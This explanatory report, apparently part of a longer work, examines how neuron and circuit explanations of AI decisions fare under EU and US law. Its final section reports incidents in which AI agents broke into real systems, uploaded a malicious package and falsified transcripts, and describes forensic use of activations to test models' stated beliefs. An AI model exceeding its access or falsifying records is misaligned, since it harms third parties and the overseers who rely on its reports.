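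Lan and colleagues want the field to turn such advice into shared audit guidelines. They describe two peer-reviewed papers that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third paper later showed that both were partly right but had used methods that made their results impossible to compare directly. An outsider who read only one of the first two papers would have had no reason to doubt it.

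Their proposed checks include:

| Problem | Check |
|---|---|
| Examples chosen because they worked | Test random or complete data and report the failures |
| No comparison with a null model | Repeat the analysis on random networks or scrambled labels |
| Correlation presented as cause | Intervene on the component |
| Result depends on the corrupted prompt | Use several kinds of prompt and report how the results vary |
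| Feature stays silent when its concept is present | Measure how many cases it misses |

Lan and colleagues propose an online platform where researchers would post replications, criticisms and negative results and gradually develop guidelines from them. They cite precedents such as MIAME, a standard for reporting experiments on gene activity, and GRADE, a system for rating medical evidence. They also warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour, and that nobody should rely on an audit system until researchers have tested and refined it in practice.

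## What the law requires of an explanation

Audit guidelines of this kind would be voluntary, but in some situations the law already requires an explanation. In the European Union, people can demand an explanation of an automated decision about them, and the makers of some AI systems will soon have to document for regulators how those systems work. In the United States, lenders have to give reasons when they refuse credit, and federal judges decide whether an expert's method is reliable enough to present to a jury. These rules set out what the recipient must be able to understand, check or challenge, but they don't mention neurons or circuits or prescribe a technical method.

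### A refused phone contract

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. A company may still make such decisions if, for example, the person has explicitly consented, but it must let her ask for human intervention, give her point of view and contest the result. Article 15(1)(h) also entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers disagreed for years about whether those words covered the individual decision or only the system in general.

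The leading case is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided by the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court. A mobile phone operator refused a woman, CK, a contract costing €10 a month after the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet automatically rated her as not creditworthy enough. The court had ruled in 2023, in a case about the German agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company relies heavily on the score. A credit agency can therefore owe the explanation even when another company makes the refusal.

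CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain its assessment. The agency replied that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more. The information it had already given her included a score and a statement that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that she needed more than this to understand her score. The city of Vienna then refused to enforce the ruling, and CK went to court again. By then there were signs that the agency's information was wrong as well as incomplete. The score it had sent her indicated very good credit, although the assessment behind the refusal had been unfavourable.

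The Viennese court appointed an expert to work out what the agency should disclose. The expert's list included the data the agency had used about CK, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this.

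### The procedure actually applied

The Court of Justice ruled that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated decision-making worked and of its result. The company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data. The court based this on the right to contest a decision, which is of little use to someone who does not know why the decision was made.

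Sending CK a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company can't refuse to explain its system on the grounds that it is too complicated. CK must at least be able to understand which of her personal data the system used.

The judgment suggests one form that an explanation of a credit profile could take, which is to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. Suppose an agency requires a score of at least 600 and calculates it as:

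score = 650 − 50 × (missed payments) + 0.02 × (monthly income in euros)

An applicant with two missed payments and an income of €1,500 scores 650 − 100 + 30 = 580. With one missed payment she would have scored 630, and with an income of €2,500 exactly 600. The agency could tell her that she would have passed with one fewer missed payment or €1,000 more a month. She can understand that without seeing the formula. The agency could give the same kind of explanation for a neural network with millions of weights by changing the inputs and running the network again, without knowing what any neuron does.

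The Court of Justice said only that the Austrian court "could" find such an explanation sufficient, and it left open which changes the explanation should cover. When two facts are each enough for a refusal, like the missed payments and postcode in the earlier lending example, the agency would have to test changes to both together. An agency could also mention the changes in income that would have helped and omit the postcode.

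The words "actually applied" mean that the explanation must be accurate, so a clear and sensible account of some other calculation would not comply. If the agency had never sent CK the profile it prepared for the phone operator, she could demand it under her general right to see her data. The agency also had to explain why that profile differed from the result it had given her on the basis of "equal weighting".

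The Viennese court had asked whether the explanation must contain enough information for CK to verify it. The Court of Justice did not adopt the expert's list as a minimum. It held that her right to check the accuracy of her own data comes from another part of Article 15, and it dealt with other people's scores together with trade secrets.

### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet's argument about secrecy succeeded only in part. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's personal data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the competing rights and decides how much the person may see. It must do this case by case, so Austria could not keep a law that generally denied access whenever a business secret was at stake. The GDPR's preamble adds that protecting secrets should not leave the person with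 no information.

So a disputed case may involve two versions of the explanation. CK needs a short one in plain language, while the court may need the formula, the data and an expert who can compare them with what the agency told her. The short version can leave out technical detail, but it has to agree with the full one.

These rules could change. In August 2026, the European Parliament was still considering a separate draft regulation that would amend the GDPR (Kowalski, 2026, *AI Act*).

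### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, contains a second right to an explanation (current text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*). The right applies when an organisation bases a decision about a person on a high-risk system's output, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must give her "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

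Article 86 applies even if the decision was not fully automated, unlike the GDPR's rules on automated decisions. If a bank employee considers a risk rating and then refuses a loan, the applicant may have no claim under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR but could have one under Article 86. However, Article 86 doesn't expressly require an account of how the system arrived at its output. The bank might satisfy it by saying that the system rated the application as risky, that the employee gave this rating great weight, and that two missed payments counted against the applicant. The European consumer organisation BEUC wants more from the article, and argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must enable consumers to challenge AI decisions effectively.

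The right covers only the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, education, law enforcement and credit assessment. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* points out that it excludes safety components in critical infrastructure, such as road traffic and the supply of water, gas and electricity. Other EU or national laws can restrict the right. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so someone in CK's position would still rely mainly on the GDPR.

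The date on which Article 86 took effect is not entirely clear, because the EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 and postponed many duties concerning high-risk systems. The consolidated text of *Article 113* sets 2 August 2026 as the general starting date and postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so going by this text, it has applied since that date.

However, the rules that define a high-risk system are in Section 1 of Chapter III, and for Annex III uses they do not apply until 2 December 2027. The text supports two arguments about what happens before that date. A bank could argue that no credit system is legally high-risk yet, so Article 86 has nothing to apply to. An applicant could answer that the legislators postponed three named sections but did not postpone the right in Article 86.

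Under the amended text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act covers high-risk systems already on the market before the postponed date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. This provision may matter more in the long run, because a bank that kept using an older system unchanged might never owe an explanation under Article 86. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

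### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American law has no general right to an explanation of automated decisions, but it has long had one for credit decisions. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which prohibits discrimination in lending, entitles a rejected applicant to a statement of specific reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to give the principal reasons. The lender cannot just say that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score.

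Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the reasons a lender gives must accurately describe the factors it actually considered, even if the applicant can't see what a factor has to do with creditworthiness. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The commentary also says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

For scoring systems, the commentary offers a method for choosing the reasons. The lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average points of people who only just passed, and reports the factors on which she fell furthest behind. For example:

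| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 10 | 60 | 50 |
| Income | 30 | 40 | 10 |
| Time at current address | 25 | 20 | None |

The lender would give payment history as the first reason and income as the second. The commentary allows other methods that produce substantially similar results.

This works well when the lender scores each factor separately and adds up the points. A neural network has no separate points for payment history, so the lender has to use an attribution method, and the reasons it reports may depend on which method and comparison group it chooses.

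The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, addressed such systems in two circulars. In 2022 it said that lenders who use complex algorithms still have to give specific and accurate reasons, even if the algorithm makes this difficult. In 2023 it added that lenders may not pick the closest item from the regulation's sample list if that item does not reflect the real reason. The Bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025, so a lender should check a circular's current status before citing it. The duty to give reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, so it does not depend on the circulars.

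The American duty is narrower than the one in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A notice that lists "missed payments" and "income" could satisfy Regulation B without telling the applicant how the lender used either fact or what would have changed the result. But the American duty is broader in one way, because it applies whether a person or a machine made the decision.

### What European regulators will be able to inspect

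Regulators need to know whether a system is acceptable for all the people it affects. The AI Act therefore requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed it, to prepare technical documentation before putting it on the market. Under the amended Article 11, the documentation must show that the system meets the Act's requirements and give authorities, "in a clear and comprehensive form", the information they need to check this. A concise summary like the one CK needed would not be enough.

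Annex IV lists the minimum contents, including:

- the system's intended purpose, architecture and general logic
- the main design choices, the reasons for them, and what the system is designed to optimise
- the training data, where it came from and how the provider selected it
- the testing procedures, the measures of accuracy and the signed test reports
- the system's known limitations, including its accuracy for particular groups of people
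- the measures that people need in order to oversee the system and interpret its output

The July 2026 amendments did not change this list, but they allow small and medium-sized companies, and some slightly larger ones, to provide the information on a simplified form. The list requires the system's general logic and the importance of its parameters, but not an account of what happens inside the system when it handles one person's application.

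Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to understand a system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, resist trusting it automatically, and override or stop it. The article refers to available tools and methods for interpreting the output but doesn't specify any. This is about as close as the Act comes to the research on neurons and circuits. A loan officer might learn more from a record of the cases where a score tends to be wrong than from a diagram of the network.

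Human oversight does not take a system out of the high-risk category. Kowalski reports that under the European Commission's draft guidelines, classification depends only on whether the system's intended purpose is one of the listed uses. The guidelines also treat several AI systems as one if their combined output influences a decision about an individual. A lender that used one model to read bank statements and another to score the results might therefore have to document the two together.

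The documentation and oversight duties apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. The original date for Annex III systems was August 2026. National authorities will do most of the checking. The Commission's AI Office is responsible for some systems, such as those a company builds on its own general-purpose model, but not for banks' systems that financial supervisors already oversee.

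Where the AI Office is responsible, the amended Act lets it order companies to provide access to their systems and "explanations relating to" them. It can appoint independent experts, inspect premises, question staff and fine companies for incorrect or misleading information. Its experts could therefore test an explanation on the system itself, which an applicant like CK cannot do.

### Expert evidence in American courts

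Suppose that a rejected applicant sues a lender for discrimination, and her expert wants to testify that the lender's network relied on her ethnicity. In an American federal court, the judge first decides whether the jury may hear this evidence. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the side that offers the expert to show that it is more likely than not that:

1. the expert's specialised knowledge will help the judge or jury
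2. the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data
3. it is the product of reliable principles and methods
4. the expert's opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case

The last two conditions are separate. If a laboratory uses a reliable blood test but lets a sample spoil, the result meets the third condition but fails the fourth.

Judges assess reliability with the help of a Supreme Court case from 1993, *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*. Two families claimed that a drug for morning sickness had caused their children's birth defects. The lower courts rejected their experts' evidence because other scientists did not generally accept the methods behind it. The Supreme Court held that general acceptance was no longer the sole test, and suggested several questions for judges to consider:

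- Can other people test the theory or technique, and has anyone done so?
- Have experts reviewed it and has a journal published it?
- What is its known or potential error rate?
- Are there standards that control how people use it?
- Does the relevant scientific community generally accept it?

These questions are guidelines, so a judge may admit evidence from a new method that few people have adopted if it has done well in tests. In 1999 the Supreme Court extended the judge's screening role to technical and other specialised experts, such as engineers, so that role would also cover someone who interprets neural networks. Rule 702 governs only federal courts, and some states still rely mainly on general acceptance.

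The conditions also don't require certainty. The other side can cross-examine the expert and call its own expert, and the jury decides whom to believe. If two experts find different circuits in the same network, a court could let both testify, provided that each used a reliable method.

### The stalled rule on machine-generated evidence

Rule 702 applies to witnesses, but a party might offer a program's output directly, such as an automatic description of the neurons that influenced a decision. The party would have to show that the evidence was authentic, for instance by describing the process that produced it and showing that the process gives accurate results. But the judge would not necessarily ask the same questions about the program's methods as about a human expert's.

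The judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules proposed a new Rule 707 to close this gap. Machine-generated evidence offered without an expert would have to meet the standards of Rule 702 if the same evidence from a human witness would have to (National Law Review, *Decoding Proposed Rule 707*, 2025). The draft exempted simple scientific instruments.

The committee had been studying AI evidence since October 2023. According to UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*, the committee voted eight to one to publish the draft for comment, but warned that publication implied no presumption in favour of the rule. The Standing Committee, which sits above it, approved publication in June 2025. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) then heard testimony at two hearings and received more than 70 written comments.

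Opinion on the rule was divided. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* notes that it seemed merely to extend an established standard, but caused widespread concern about its scope and side effects. The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, called the rule too broad.

On 7 May 2026 the Advisory Committee decided not to send the draft forward. *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results* (Overley, 2026) reported that the committee's members wanted to review a survey of nearly 1,000 judges and hold a symposium with litigators and technology specialists. In early June the Standing Committee returned the draft for revision and further study, together with the separate problem of deepfakes. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years.

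The committee scheduled the symposium for October 2026. According to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, its purpose was to consider whether Rule 707 and a draft rule on deepfakes, 901(c), were needed. On 16 October, IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) said that judges were still considering rule changes and that few cases of deepfake evidence had been reported. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project, partly because of the burden on litigators and the difficulty of defining AI. Rule 707 remains a draft, so federal judges must handle machine-generated explanations under the existing rules.

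## How neuron and circuit explanations fare against legal requirements

An explanation of an automated decision can fail these rules in two ways. It may be true but useless to the person entitled to it, as when a lender sends an applicant a diagram of the connections in its neural network. Or it may be usable but unreliable, because a second expert would have explained the decision differently. Better research methods could fix the second problem, but they won't turn a description of neurons into something an applicant can act on.

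### One refusal, three explanations

Suppose that a lender's network has a single hidden neuron, N, and approves any score of zero or more:

N = ReLU(2 × missed payments − years with current bank)

score = 2 × monthly income in thousands of euros − 1.5 × N

An applicant has missed two payments, has been with her bank for one year and earns €2,000 a month. N is 4 − 1 = 3, her score is 4 − 4.5 = −0.5, and the lender refuses the loan. It could explain the refusal in three ways:

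- By a neuron: a neuron that tracks repayment risk had an activation of 3.
- By a circuit: her missed payments added 4 to that neuron's sum and her year with the bank took away 1. The neuron then lowered her score by 4.5, while her income raised it by 4.
- By the facts that would have changed the result: she would have got the loan with one missed payment instead of two, or with €250 more a month.

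All three are true, but the first includes no fact about the applicant, so it doesn't meet the Court of Justice's requirement that she be able to tell which of her data the lender used. "Repayment risk" is also hardly more specific than the statements about failing scores that Regulation B rules out.

The circuit identifies the facts, and a patient applicant could follow it in a network this small. Real circuits are much bigger. Arora and colleagues needed about 200 neurons to account for a language model's choice between "is" and "are". The applicant would find a diagram of that size no easier to understand than the complex formula that the Court of Justice considered insufficient.

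The lender can produce the third explanation without looking inside the network, but it is incomplete, because the applicant would also have got the loan with one more year at her bank, which would have made N 2 and her score 1. An expert who had seen the circuit would have known to test this. A circuit is therefore more useful to a court or regulator checking the lender's short explanation than to the applicant who receives it.

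In *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Chung, Chung and colleagues (2024) also distinguish explanations by audience. They interpret American credit law and the GDPR as implying that an average person should be able to understand the explanation. A company trying to prove that its system did not cause someone's loss would need to publish far more about its data and methods.

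### Causes and justifications

Some legal scholars doubt that explanations of this kind serve the law's purposes at all. In *Bridging the Transparency Gap*, Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023) compared research on explainable AI with the draft AI Act. They argue that computer scientists tend to treat transparency as a property of an algorithm that is worth having for its own sake, while European law treats it as a means to other ends, such as contesting a decision or working out who is to blame for a wrong one. An accurate explanation of a circuit may not help with either of these tasks.

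Gyevnar and colleagues also repeat an earlier warning that a right to an explanation could be an illusion. Companies might keep making poor decisions as long as each came with some explanation, even one that nobody could use to challenge the result. They also point out that many explanation tools count as AI systems under the Act's definition. A language model that labels the neurons in a lender's model could be one. They think regulators should assess such a tool together with the system it explains, but found that the draft might treat them separately.

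Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, go further. They identify four reasons why the law asks decision-makers for reasons:

- to make the decision better and fairer
- to help the person affected challenge it
- to respect both people as responsible agents
- to strengthen the decision-maker's authority

The first purpose depends on human psychology. An official who knows she will have to defend a refusal in writing is likely to take more care over it, but a network makes the same calculation whether or not anyone will ask about it later. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues conclude that explanations given to the users of AI systems fail to serve the first three purposes or are unsuited to them. The explanations do serve the fourth, and the researchers consider this dangerous because a persuasive explanation can make people accept a decision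 they ought to contest.

They also distinguish explaining a decision from justifying it. An explanation gives the main factors that led to the decision, and a justification also gives the reasons it was right. No circuit could supply a justification. If a network refuses people because of their postcodes, even a perfect account of the neurons involved would not show whether postcodes ought to count.

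The argument is strongest if the network is the only decision-maker, but people at the lender chose the network, its training data and the score needed for approval, and a duty to explain refusals may make them more careful. Explanations can also help people challenge decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the mismatch between the agency's explanation and its actual assessment was a sign that something was wrong. The critique also concerns explanations for ordinary users, so it applies less to an expert who examines a network for a court.

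### Would two analysts file the same statement?

In *Explanation Multiplicity* (August 2026), Mahale asked whether two competent analysts preparing the technical documentation that the AI Act requires would file the same statement about the same model if they used the same software with different but defensible settings. He tested GPT-2 small on choosing the right name to complete a sentence. Before the main experiment, he preregistered his plan and drafted two versions of the abstract so that he could not present either outcome as a surprise.

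Mahale took every setting from a published implementation. Each search for a circuit combined one of seven ways to score connections, one of seven ways to overwrite activations, one of two prompt formats and one of five random samples of prompts. Five of the overwriting methods also needed one of four kinds of corrupted prompts. That makes 7 × (2 + 5 × 4) × 2 × 5 = 1,540 searches. With four evaluation metrics and three thresholds for choosing the circuit's size, there were 18,480 combinations, which he calls specifications.

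A software error made one of the scoring methods crash every time, which left 15,840 specifications. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the threshold. The other 7,561 each produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a statement of where most of it lay (early, middle or late layers) and how large it was (sparse, moderate or distributed).

Nine different statements resulted. The most common, "early layers, distributed", made up 41.1 per cent of the total, and "late layers, sparse" another 28.5 per cent. These two statements contradict each other, although they describe the same model doing the same task.

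Mahale summarised the disagreement with a flip rate, the share of pairs of specifications that gave different statements:

flip rate = 1 − (pairs that agree) / (all pairs)

Suppose ten analysts split six to four between two statements. Of the 45 possible pairs of analysts, 15 agree within the group of six and 6 agree within the group of four. The other 24 pairs disagree, so the flip rate is 24/45, or 0.53. The modal share, which is the share of analysts who chose the most common statement, is 0.6.

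He proposes that a company should be allowed to file a statement only if:

modal share ≥ 1 − α

Here α is the tolerance for disagreement, for which Mahale considered values of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. Even at 0.2, at least eight of the ten analysts would have to agree. An eight-to-two split would pass, although 16 of the 45 pairs of analysts (36 per cent) would disagree.

GPT-2's circuits failed at every tolerance, with a flip rate of 73.2 per cent and a modal share of 41.1 per cent. Mahale also produced statements for the person affected by a decision, focusing on the part of the input that mattered. The simplest version of these statements took two forms, but it still differed in 39.5 per cent of pairs, and its modal share was 72.9 per cent, below the required 80.

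Some of the disagreement came from circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. Mahale therefore repeated the comparison with various controls:

| Comparison | Pairs with different statements (%) |
|---|---|
| All circuits | 73.2 |
| Same evaluation metric | 59.4 |
| Size left out of the statement | 57.3 |
| Circuits of equal size | 27.5 |
| Equal size, and size left out of the statement | 27.1 |
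| Random circuits of equal size | 42.3 |

Agreeing on a metric made analysts' statements more consistent than standardizing any other setting did, but not nearly consistent enough. Controlling for circuit size helped much more. Even when their circuits were the same size and they reported only the layers, analysts would have contradicted each other about a quarter of the time. The circuits did carry information about the model, since statements based on them were more consistent than statements based on random circuits of the same size.

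The 27 per cent figure includes circuits whose agreement means little. All the circuits with 5,000 or more connections led to the same statement, but so did random circuits of that size, because they involve every attention head and MLP layer in the model. At each size from 10 to 2,000 connections, between 34 and 58 per cent of pairs disagreed.

Bayat Makou and colleagues had found that circuits with different connections can carry out the same computation, which might make such disagreements harmless. Mahale checked whether his circuits got the same examples right. They agreed on 60 per cent, but almost all of that agreement would be expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015. The smallest circuits, which made up a third of the results, got only about half the examples right, so an inspector might well reject them before comparing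 statements. But kappa stayed below 0.05 even for the largest and most accurate circuits.

The study covers one small model and one task. Mahale has preregistered a repeat on Pythia-160M but had not run it when he published. He also counted every combination of settings equally, whereas real analysts might mostly choose a few popular ones. Because the threshold rule discarded far more circuits under some metrics than others, one metric supplied 52 per cent of the statements. The statements cover a circuit's location and size but not what it does, so analysts who disagreed about the layers might all have reported that GPT-2 finds the repeated name and outputs the other one.

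Under Mahale's filing criterion, a regulator doesn't need to decide which settings are correct. The company lists the settings that a competent analyst could defend, with a published source for each, and reports how many lead to the same statement. But a company could list only settings it knows will agree, so an outside expert would need the chance to add others. Agreement also doesn't guarantee that the statement is true. If a network had two interchangeable components, ten analysts who removed one component at a time would all wrongly report that neither mattered, and the modal share would be 1.

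### A circuit under the *Daubert* factors

An American judge would consider this kind of disagreement along with the other *Daubert* factors. According to a post on the Drug and Device Law Blog (2026), these factors are tricky to apply to AI. Suppose the rejected applicant sues, and her expert presents a circuit as evidence that the lender's network relied on her ethnicity.

Her evidence is strongest on the testing factor. She can predict how the score will change if she removes a component, and the lender's expert can repeat the experiment on the same network. She needs access to the network to do this. The lender may object that the network is a trade secret, but judges can seal records and issue protective orders. Without access, her evidence would be hard to defend. *Reliability and Admissibility of AI-Generated Forensic Evidence in Criminal Trials* (2026) argues that a court cannot meaningfully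 assess an algorithm until it knows the design, the data and how the developers validated it. The experts may also disagree about what counts as passing a test. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) calls the standards for judging such explanations ad hoc and proposes axioms to replace them.

Peer review gives the expert some support, since leading machine-learning conferences have published many of the methods. But reviewers also approved the two contradictory papers that Lan and colleagues describe. Much of the criticism that would help a judge, such as failed replications, is scattered across forum posts, chat servers and private messages. Reviewers have also examined only the general method, not her use of it on this lender's network.

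The error rate is her weakest point. Nobody knows how often a circuit found in an ordinary network identifies the wrong cause, because the true cause is unknown. Mahale's results give a rough lower limit for his own experiment. If only one of the nine statements can be true, at most 41.1 per cent of specifications produced it, so at least 58.9 per cent were wrong. That assumption may be too strict, since two statements could each accurately describe what their own settings measured. But a lawyer for the lender would still bring up the figure.

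Rule 702 requires reliable methods, but it doesn't require an AI system to be explainable. *Network Intrusion Forensic Detection System with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a contrary view, shared by several sources, that courts need a system to be explainable before they can admit its output. A party might establish reliability by testing the system's results, because a system can have a known error rate even if nobody can explain it. A lender might know, for example, that 4 per cent of the borrowers it approves fail to repay. The applicant's expert can't establish reliability this way, because her evidence is the explanation itself.

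She could point only to proposed standards. Lan and colleagues call for shared audit guidelines, and Mahale offers a filing protocol, but no body enforces either. Miller and colleagues reviewed seven studies, each of which had tested circuits in a different way.

Whether an explanation meets the general acceptance test depends on what the expert witness claims. Researchers widely accept that activation patching shows the effect of changing a component, but they do not agree that current methods reveal how a whole network works. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka report that the field has seen little use outside research, and warn that researchers may impose their own interpretations on a network. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from ambitious reverse engineering to more practical problems. Lindsey (2026) described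 a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Both teams still use internal evidence, but a judge might notice that two leading groups have moved away from the complete explanations that a strong claim in court would need.

As of early December 2026, no court or regulator appears to have ruled on neuron or circuit evidence, although an unpublished or obscure decision could exist. In *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of a manual for US federal judges, Baker and Hobart (2025) say that case law on AI is limited and that methods for explaining AI outputs will change rapidly. They advise judges to examine the facts of each system and its use, even as precedents accumulate.

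### The case for admitting imperfect evidence

A supporter of circuit evidence could reply that courts routinely accept uncertain expertise. If courts excluded every method that might give a different result when someone else uses it, they would have few experts left.

The reply works best for narrow claims. Suppose the expert testifies that she replaced one neuron's activation with its average over 5,000 applications, and that the applicant's score rose from −0.5 to 0.8. Anyone who follows the same steps on the same network will get the same numbers. Mahale's study gives no reason to exclude this testimony, since it varied the steps. The reply is weaker if she adds that the neuron represents ethnicity, or that the neurons she found are the whole reason for the refusal. A judge could admit the measurement and exclude the interpretation, because Rule 702 requires each opinion to reflect a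 reliable application of the method.

Supporters can also point out that simpler explanation methods have serious faults. According to Chung and colleagues, every method has several ways to fail, and none is clearly better than the others. Gyevnar and colleagues note that different methods can explain the same data very differently. In tests by Bilodeau and colleagues, two of the most popular methods did little better than guessing. If lenders may use such methods to choose the reasons on a refusal notice, holding circuits to a much higher standard seems inconsistent.

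But this comparison mostly counts against the simpler methods. Chung and colleagues fear that companies will treat explanations as a formality, which would give everyone a false sense of security. An applicant is often better off testing changes to her data directly, which doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation of a neuron.

Even that may not be enough for AI agents, which take many steps and use other software. In *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) expect companies to comply with explanation rules mainly by reconstructing an agent's inputs, tool calls, approvals and outcomes. They think current methods are far from giving a full mechanistic account of an agent's behaviour over a long task, but that researchers could study particular safety-critical mechanisms sooner.

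### Using a circuit as a lead

Evidence from inside a network can help an auditor decide what to test, even if no one presents it in court. Suppose she finds a neuron in the lender's network that seems to respond to postcodes in mainly minority neighbourhoods. She takes 1,000 past applications, changes only the postcodes and runs the network again. If 80 decisions change, she has evidence of the postcode's effect that a judge can understand without hearing about neurons. If none change, she has probably misread the neuron, or its effect is too small to alter these decisions.

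Anthropic has used internal evidence in a similar way. In 2026 it disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models, connected to the internet by mistake, broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Its first report accepted what the models wrote in their reasoning, that they believed they were in a simulation. Anthropic later decided that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on those statements, and looked for other evidence.

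Much of that evidence for Claude Mythos 5, which had uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, came from investigators rerunning the model from particular points in the record after editing what it could see. Clearer signs that the internet was real barely changed what the model did, and it stopped only when those signs were unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that saw single results from the incident, without the earlier steps, were much more likely to recognise that the results came from a real system. Anthropic's analysis of the model's activations pointed the same way, but the company said it only "weakly" suggested that the model's statements differed from its internal state.

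Lindsey reports that forensic investigations of this kind are a growing part of the interpretability team's work, because they often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Internal evidence may matter most where other records are unreliable. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) discusses a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an evaluation organisation, investigated the incident using about 1,300 transcripts and found that the agents had falsified parts of roughly 7 per cent of those it evaluated.

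Henry found no mention of activations or interpretability in METR's 91-page report. The investigators could not query the main model, so they could not have examined its internal state. Henry argues that such models look unreadable partly because nobody tries to read them, though he accepts that the tools are young. In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) make the related legal argument that developers should not make AI systems more capable in ways that make them harder for people to scrutinise.

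Evidence from inside a network is much less useful for clearing a system of suspicion. If the auditor finds no neuron for postcodes, that doesn't prove that postcodes played no part in the lender's decisions, just as the lack of a San Francisco neuron in CLIP didn't show that the model couldn't recognise the city. The lender would still have to change the postcodes and compare the results.
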